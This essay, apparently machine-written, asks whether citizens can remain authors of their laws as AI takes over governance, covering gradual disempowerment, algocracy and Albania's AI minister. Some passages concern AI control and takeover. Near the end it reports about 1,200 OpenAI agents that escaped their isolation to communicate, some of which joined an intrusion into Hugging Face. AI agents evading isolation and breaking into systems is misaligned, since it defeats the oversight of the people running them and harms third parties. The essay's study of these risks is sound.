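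Lovett and Zuehl's theory suggests that voters can author a central bank's existence and its target, but not each change in interest rates. They say much the same about village elders who rule only while everyone accepts them. Voters have a weaker claim for the European Central Bank, because every EU member must ratify a treaty amendment to change its mandate. Kolodny has to explain why a powerful governor isn't everybody's superior. According to Bistagnino's *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (2025), Kolodny holds that representative democracy can avoid inferiority if citizens retain enough control over decisions.

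Suppose voters approve a 300-page constitution without reading it because its supporters promise that it will end corruption. Clause 140 lets the president dismiss judges. The voters caused that clause to become law, but they did not jointly intend it, just as Anscombe's man at the pump did not intend the odd shadow he cast. Lovett (2020) argues that political ignorance stops people from knowing the outcomes of their choices, and that people who are easily swayed don't choose independently. Citizens could repair the damage through what Pettit calls editing, by challenging the clause later, but the clause weakens the courts they would need. Kolodny should also object that the drafters had far more influence than the voters, even though every voter had one vote.

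Stilz's account is more lenient, since the voters could come to affirm the new state without reading its constitution. People who reject an unread text are also in a better position than those who accept it, because they know what they are keeping. Opponents of the EU's Lisbon Treaty in Ireland used the slogan "If you don't know, vote no" in 2008.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, so that the dead would not govern the living. Rousseau held that people silently confirm an old law if they could repeal it but don't, which resolves Jefferson's concern only if repeal is a realistic option. Amending the United States Constitution requires three-quarters of the states, so thirteen can block a change, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5% of the population. Because so small a minority can block an amendment,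 the lack of one is poor evidence that people agree with the existing rule.

Kolodny sees rigid rules inherited from the dead as only a practical problem, because the dead are nobody's superiors. Lovett and Zuehl think such rules also deprive the living of authorship, much as the algorithm does. On Stilz's account, the living can make an inherited constitution their own by willingly upholding it, though she would also want them to be free to criticise it.

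### Orders that nobody designed

All this may seem to exaggerate how far societies have ever authored their own rules. In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson observed that nations stumble on institutions that result from human action but not from human design. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this idea central to his work. The price of bread in a city, for example, emerges as bakers, millers and shoppers each act on what they know, and no planner could have worked it out. Languages and customs develop in a similar way, and so did much of English common law, which judges built up case by case. If most of the rules people live by arose like this, a society that stops writing its own laws might not give up much.

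Ferguson and Hayek were right that many rules were never designed, but people can still change them. Swedes had driven on the left for generations when their parliament decided to switch, and on 3 September 1967 the whole country began driving on the right. Nobody had designed the Swedish custom of addressing people by title, and no law ended it, but in the same period Swedes largely replaced it with the informal *du* once enough of them wanted to speak differently.

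Lovett and Zuehl describe the opposite situation, an imagined society in which friends must always be polite to one another and nobody can relax the rule, even if both friends would enjoy some sarcasm. They think this makes the friendships worse. Real couples usually begin with inherited ideas about marriage, but they can revise them and so become joint authors of their own marriage.

Hayek would warn that people who can change an order may still not understand it well enough to improve it. If a city votes to halve the price of bread, for example, its bakers may stop baking. But he also accepted that law can reach a dead end that only legislation can get it out of. His argument is a reason to change some things cautiously, but it gives people no reason to want to lose the ability to change them.

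The Swedish switch also shows that a society can change a rule even when the change is unpopular. In an advisory referendum in 1955, about 83% of voters rejected driving on the right, but Parliament went ahead anyway. Voters could have punished the parties responsible, so they had some of the control Pettit describes. But those who opposed the decision to the end were not its joint authors.

### The case of rule-writing

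Rousseau would not have objected to the benefits office's arrangement merely because an AI system drafts the rules that legislators adopt. He thought that a new state needed a *lawgiver* of exceptional intelligence, and noted that Greek cities often gave this job to foreigners. But his lawgiver could only propose laws, which needed the people's approval in a free vote. He also expected ordinary people not to understand the lawgiver's reasons, and allowed the lawgiver to win them over by claiming the support of the gods. A legislature that passes a savings limit because the AI system is known to be clever accepts it on similar grounds.

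*Self-governing systems* (2025) defines self-governance as including selecting, modifying, applying and enforcing a group's rules. In rule-writing, the AI does much of the selecting and applying, and the legislators keep the power to modify. On Pettit's account, that power is valuable if voters can push the legislators to use it and if successful complaints lead to new rules. On Lovett and Zuehl's account, citizens who wanted to protect widows might author that general aim but not the savings limit.

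Citizens would not become authors of their laws just because an AI system drafted whatever they would want if they were better informed, as its supplier might claim. Lovett and Zuehl reject the same argument as a defense of legislatures chosen by lottery, because they think only what people actually want can make a law express their will. On Stilz's account, citizens could willingly support a state whose rules came from a machine, so she would have less reason to object. Kolodny would presumably focus on the people who own or instruct the machine, since they could gain power over everyone else.

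The accounts therefore set different conditions for a self-authoring society:

- *Pettit:* citizens have equal influence over their lawmakers, this influence steers the law in a direction they accept, they can contest laws effectively, and nobody can take these powers away at will.
- *Lovett and Zuehl:* citizens share authentic aims, choose among decent alternatives, and take part in bringing about laws that express those aims.
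- *Stilz:* the state protects basic rights, and most citizens freely affirm and sustain it together.
- *Kolodny:* no one is politically superior to anyone else. This is a condition for a good democracy, and a society could meet it without being the author of its rules.

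## Whether citizens can remain authors when AI is more capable

Pettit, Stilz, and Lovett and Zuehl all assume that what citizens do makes some difference to the state. Highly capable AI could undermine this assumption if the state no longer needs its citizens and so stops responding to them, or if the state looks after them so well that they have nothing left to decide.

### Institutions that no longer need people

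*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. It argues that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and because institutions need people. A treasury needs taxpayers, an army needs soldiers who will obey, and a benefits office needs staff, who might refuse to apply a cruel rule. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they depended on their citizens for money and soldiers.

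Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly all the work that institutions need.
2. Competition rewards firms and states that hand work and decisions to AI, and those that hold back lose ground.
3. Institutions therefore stop depending on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
4. That dependence is much of what keeps institutions responsive, and votes, savings and public opinion can't do the job alone.
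5. So institutions drift away from what people want, and people may lose the means to bring them back.

Citizens could lose their influence over the state without anyone wanting that outcome. Suppose a neighbouring country runs its courts, tax collection and benefits office with AI at a tenth of the cost, and spends the savings on its army. Other governments feel they have to follow. Most people lose their wages, so the state taxes the profits of AI companies and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this reverses an old relationship, in which the state depended on what citizens earned, and makes citizens depend on what the state pays them.

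### Whether AI will displace people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first step of this argument. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, because companies have to find uses for it and reorganise their work around it. As machines take over some tasks, people move to others. Truck drivers, for example, also inspect their vehicles, secure freight and talk to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

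They also deny that AI will be more capable than people in the sense that matters. Humans became powerful by using tools, so the right comparison is between AI and people using AI. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

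The prediction about persuasion is hard to assess. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI raised more for charity than canvassers did, but donors could give up at most £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests of this kind because people often give to charity anyway. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that AI has not manipulated elections, as many people predicted it would. But citizens can lose political influence without acting against their interests. A system that changed what most voters thought about the savings limit would have power over the law even if no voter gave up any money.

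Slow diffusion gives people time, but it doesn't rule out disempowerment, which can also be gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that AI's effects could arrive gradually even if AI differs greatly from earlier technologies. When machines replaced muscles, people turned to working with their brains, and *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks what they will turn to if machines replace those too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify what AI should do and supervise it. That holds only as long as people supervise better than another AI system would, and Anthropic already uses automatic monitors to check most of what its agents do.

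Narayanan and Kapoor also expect competition to limit delegation, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. This pressure does discourage carelessness, but it weakens as systems become more reliable, and it doesn't apply to a system that does exactly what its owner wants at the public's expense.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes things worse, but none that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widely believed warning about AI could likewise set off resistance long before the events it predicts. Jedlička borrows an image from *War and Technology*: technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through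 it.

Resistance makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, though it may succeed only in some countries. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that restrict AI to protect their citizens' influence will end up weaker than those that don't. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, replies that only a handful of companies and the governments of the United States and China would need to cooperate, and that they could bargain repeatedly with help from trustworthy AI. In *Also very rough response*, a discussion of these notes, one of the Kulveit paper's authors answers that they would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Some leaders might also accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

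### What keeps a state responsive

Kulveit complains in a follow-up, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, that readers who accept the economic part of the argument often avoid its implications for the state. The usual evidence about states comes from rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states lose their incentive to look after people, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent oil money on health care, schools and public jobs. People in these two monarchies do lack political power, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' narrower claim that oil income makes a state more independent of its citizens.

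Norway also became rich from oil, after 1969, but it remained a democracy. It already had strong institutions by then, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they come first. But Norway still taxes its workers, so its case can't show what would happen if the state needed nobody's labour.

Welfare benefits are a smaller counterexample. Many claimants pay little tax and do no paid work, yet legislators vote to support them, some out of conviction and others because claimants and their relatives vote. But the money comes largely from workers who may need the same help one day. It's unclear how long the support would last if hardly anyone worked.

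*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* examines whether institutions now serve people as well as the gradual disempowerment argument assumes. Kulveit and colleagues call them only "fairly aligned" with what people want. If institutions are less responsive than that, citizens have less to lose but also weaker means of correcting further drift.

An obvious reply to the fourth step, given in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is that people will still be able to vote and will keep the power to regulate AI. In the online discussion, a defender of the argument responds that formal power can outlast real power. In the thirteenth century, the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he no longer has either power.

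Another participant objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, the French beheaded Louis XVI, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers with these examples in mind. This history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual drift. But ideas also played a part. Aristocrats read Voltaire, and some came to agree with writers who wanted to give the people more power. AI systems that supply most of the news and arguments citizens read could likewise persuade them to give up their own power, although people could also pay for systems that argue the other side.

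*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more basic objection. Even if wages disappear, the income from AI goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people. If AI does what its owners intend, it's hard to see how *all* humans would lose control. Defenders reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. They add that, at the time of the discussion, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

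This objection may show that humans would keep control, but it does little to show that ordinary citizens would share in it. Its author expects AI to concentrate power among a small number of owners, executives and officials. If a few dozen people directed a society through obedient machines, the society would have human authors, but its citizens would not be among them. By Pettit's and Kolodny's standards, that would be no better than the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

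### A perfectly fair administrator

Suppose instead that an AI administrator considers all citizens' interests, sets the fairest possible savings limit and pays the widow before she has to ask. Lovett and Zuehl used an imaginary deity to suggest that people lose something when their laws come from outside, even if those laws are perfect. The philosopher John Danaher had raised a similar concern in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), taking the word "algocracy", meaning rule by algorithms, from the sociologist A. Aneesh.

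Danaher argues that a legitimate political procedure must not only produce good results but also let people take part in it and understand it. Under algocracy, they may be able to do neither, even if the results are good. He is responding to an argument for giving power to experts. If some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, then it seems that those people should decide. The argument is more tempting when an algorithm has a long record of accurate results.

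He considered two responses. People could resist such systems, but they would give up the benefits, which might include lives saved. Or they could accommodate the systems, for instance by adding human reviewers or improving human abilities, but he doubted this would be enough. The same gap in capability makes it hard to judge appeals against AI decisions.

Citizens can understand their laws well without taking part in making them. For example, an AI administrator might write every rule itself, then explain each one in plain language and answer every question citizens ask.

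Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, discusses the Culture in his essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). The Culture is a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where superintelligent machines called Minds run everything and humans live long, comfortable lives. Yudkowsky complains that the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. He would prefer, at least at first, to build powerful AI that is not a person, so that people would not be overshadowed by greater minds.

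*Free to Optimize* (2009) considers how AI could help people while leaving them in charge of their lives. Yudkowsky begins with legal precedent. Judges who ignored it might decide some cases better, but nobody could plan around their rulings. Predictable law lets people shape their own futures. A powerful AI might similarly improve the background rules of the world and then leave people to pursue their aims, instead of steering each person towards the best result.

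Yudkowsky's proposal could preserve people's authorship of their own lives, which is valuable. A claimant who knows what support she can count on has more say in her career than one whom a benevolent system quietly guides into bookkeeping. But citizens are also supposed to be authors of the background rules, including the savings limit, and the proposal could end that authorship.

Citizens might reply that they authored the whole arrangement. If they freely appoint the administrator, set its aims and can dismiss it, their relationship to it resembles that of British voters to the Bank of England. But the Bank pursues an inflation target, whereas an administrator told to govern well must first decide what that means. The voters would have authored little beyond the appointment, and their children would have had no part in that.

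### More control than citizens have now

These arguments compare AI with an ideal that few citizens attain. In most democracies, officials draft the bills, lobbyists suggest amendments, and few voters read any of it. People with lawyers and spare time are the most likely to get their objections heard. AI could give everyone else more control than they have now. It could tell the widow which clause made her claim fail, find people in the same position, help them write an amendment, and show them how their representatives voted on it. Voters could ask what clause 140 of a constitution does before approving it. Experts and officials already hold much of the power that AI might take, and many people would find it easier to put repeated questions to an AI than to a ministry.

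Experiments on group discussion offer some support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports the best-known one, which tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose a winner by simulating an election. Members then criticised the winning statement and the system revised it.

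The researchers recruited 5,734 people across several experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the machine may not do better than a professional mediator. Members never talked to one another, and the system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a mistake. The language model is also several generations old, so the experiment is a poor guide to what current systems can do. It is still fairly encouraging as a test of authorship, because the members' criticisms changed the text, much as Cao requires. But the researchers chose the questions, and no government had to act on the answers.

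Later projects have involved more people and real places. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the city's next 25 years. According to the organisers, almost 8,000 people took part, submitting about 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes on one another's suggestions. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit then helped with the reading by sorting the results into themes. The participants had volunteered, so they may not represent the city, and officials remained free to ignore their views.

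*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook of 34 chapters on AI and democracy. In one chapter, Sharoff observes that public debate favours people who already know its vocabulary, and suggests that AI could help others turn their experiences into arguments. A widow, for example, may know only that the funeral took all the money. Veri and colleagues ask whether language models can hold a coherent view of a debate and weigh trade-offs as human deliberators do. Pournaras reports that fairer voting methods in the Swiss city of Aarau and elsewhere produced more winners and represented voters better. A city could achieve much of that gain without AI by changing how it counts votes.

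A bolder idea is to give every citizen an AI delegate that follows politics and argues for her interests. Kulveit and colleagues list this among possible remedies, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* favours something similar. A delegate could follow thousands of decisions that no citizen has time to watch. But if most delegates ran on the same two or three models, they might all make the same mistakes. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agreement among such agents may provide little independent evidence. And correctly predicting a citizen's opinion doesn't make her an author of the law if she never works out what she thinks.

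### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of public procurement. He said it would free public tenders from corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Albania's National Agency for Information Society developed it with Microsoft.

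Diella had much less legal power than its title implied. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", so a human held the authority. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step. Reuters reported at the time that the government had not explained what human oversight Diella would have, or how it would stop people from manipulating the system.

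Rama is therefore accountable for Diella to Parliament, which can question him, and to voters, who can remove him. Whether anyone is answerable for a particular tender depends on whether a person judged the criteria that the system applies to bids. To challenge the result, a losing company would need to know those criteria and have access to a reviewer who could reverse it. Calling Diella a minister makes this harder, because "the minister decided" no longer identifies anyone who could explain the decision.

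The argument for Diella was that software, unlike officials, doesn't take bribes. But people still write the tender specifications, choose the data and maintain the software. In December 2025 prosecutors accused the head of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, of rigging tenders, and a court placed them under house arrest. The accusations are unproven and didn't concern Diella's decisions, but they show why bidders would need to trust the people behind the system as well as the system.

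### Good results without authorship

Some people think authorship matters much less than whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that shared people's goals and was better at pursuing them. It compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

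This is a serious position. A widow who can't pay her rent needs money more than she needs a say in the savings limit. If an AI administrator could end hunger, people who kept control for its own sake would be letting others starve. A meaningful life doesn't seem to require a part in government either. Most people in history had none, and many found meaning in family, friends, work and religion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a task doesn't become meaningless just because an AI could do it better.

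*Does meaning require authorship?*, a short response to Amodei, raises the concern that many people find meaning in causing things to happen as well as enjoying the results. A scientist wants to make the discovery herself, and a doctor wants to save lives. If AI drives history from now on, the future may not depend on what people do, which would be a loss for people with large ambitions. But a parent also makes things happen, and she would still do so if an AI system ran the treasury well.

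The comparison with a ten-year-old leaves out that parents decide for children partly so that the children can later decide for themselves, a stage the administrator's citizens would never reach. It also depends on people being able to tell a wise administrator from one that only seems wise. If they can't, they have a reason to keep control even if authorship has no value in itself, because they may need to correct mistakes. Someone who cares only about results should therefore be very reluctant to accept an arrangement that nobody could undo. The two views conflict most sharply over an administrator that never makes mistakes, but nobody has any prospect of verifying that an administrator is infallible.

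### Reserving, reversing and directing

One way to keep the choice with people is to reserve certain decisions for them, such as constitutional changes, the use of force and the definition of need. Rost doubts that such limits would hold. Kulveit and colleagues share this doubt and regard such measures mostly as stopgaps, because each restriction sacrifices some benefit, and the greater the benefit, the stronger the incentive to get round the restriction. Reserving a decision for people also doesn't guarantee that they make it themselves, since legislators who have to vote on the savings limit may simply ask an AI system how to vote.

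Another approach is to delegate freely but reversibly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the disempowerment of surviving humans as permanent only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. On this view, whether people can still revise the arrangement matters more than how much they delegate to AI. A legislature could test this by switching off the AI benefits system for one week each year and having people decide the claims. Claimants would wait longer that week, but legislators would find out whether the office could still do the work without AI.

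Törnberg proposes that people keep authority over the purposes of AI institutions while agents choose the methods. He begins with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He concludes that aligning each agent is not enough, because groups of agents develop their own practices.

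Törnberg draws on three levels of rules distinguished by the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the benefits office, *operational* rules would govern how the system handles a claim, *collective-choice* rules would govern how the office changes those rules, and *constitutional* rules would determine who has the authority to change them. Törnberg would give agents freedom in their everyday work but keep human authority over priorities and acceptable risks. He adds that this authority must itself be accountable to the people it affects, so it could not rest with a few dozen owners.

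But purposes and methods are hard to separate. Legislators who tell a system to support people in need have stated a purpose but haven't said whether a widow with money for a funeral is in need. To keep control of the purpose, they would have to examine cases where the system's interpretation might surprise them. Törnberg's examples come mostly from scientific publishing, and he presents his principles as hypotheses to test on groups of agents. Nobody yet knows how well they would work in a government.

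### A slower pace, and who decides

These arrangements take time to build, which is one reason to want AI to advance more slowly. An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, took up the question of pace, and EU advisers returned to it in a statement on 16 November. In between, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece by the political movement Eumans, summarises his three steps:

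- independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees
- shared safety standards among laboratories in democratic countries
- coordination with China where possible

Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call, though Altman stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping.

Amodei's proposal is limited because he thinks democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry criticised "vicious competition". European governments want to move both faster and more safely. Report.az's *Costa* (2026) describes a November meeting at which EU leaders discussed catching up in AI, and the president of the European Commission put the cost of technological sovereignty at 500 billion euros or more. UA.News' *EU ministers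 call for global AI safety pact* reports that ministers from several EU countries called for stronger international cooperation on safety on 1 December.

A slower pace would not by itself make citizens authors. If companies choose the speed and decide what to do with the extra time, citizens get a safer schedule, but they don't set it. This is why Eumans complains that a handful of companies and two governments still determine the terms almost entirely.

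*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, because people will understand a gradual problem better once it starts and will have better AI to help them. Waiting is sensible if people will still have enough influence by then to act on what they learn. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* instead recommends that governments start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

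Somebody also has to decide which decisions to reserve for humans, and every candidate has a weakness. AI companies would be restricting their own products. A government could reserve decisions for its ministers and call that human control. Judges could enforce a list of reserved decisions, but they would have little democratic authority to write one. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot, followed by a referendum, would have a better claim to choose, though its members would probably rely on AI to understand the options.

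Citizens could still decide for themselves if they compared rival AI systems, heard from people who would lose under each option, and could reopen the decision later. But a government might ignore their decision, and citizens can do more about that while it still needs their work and taxes.
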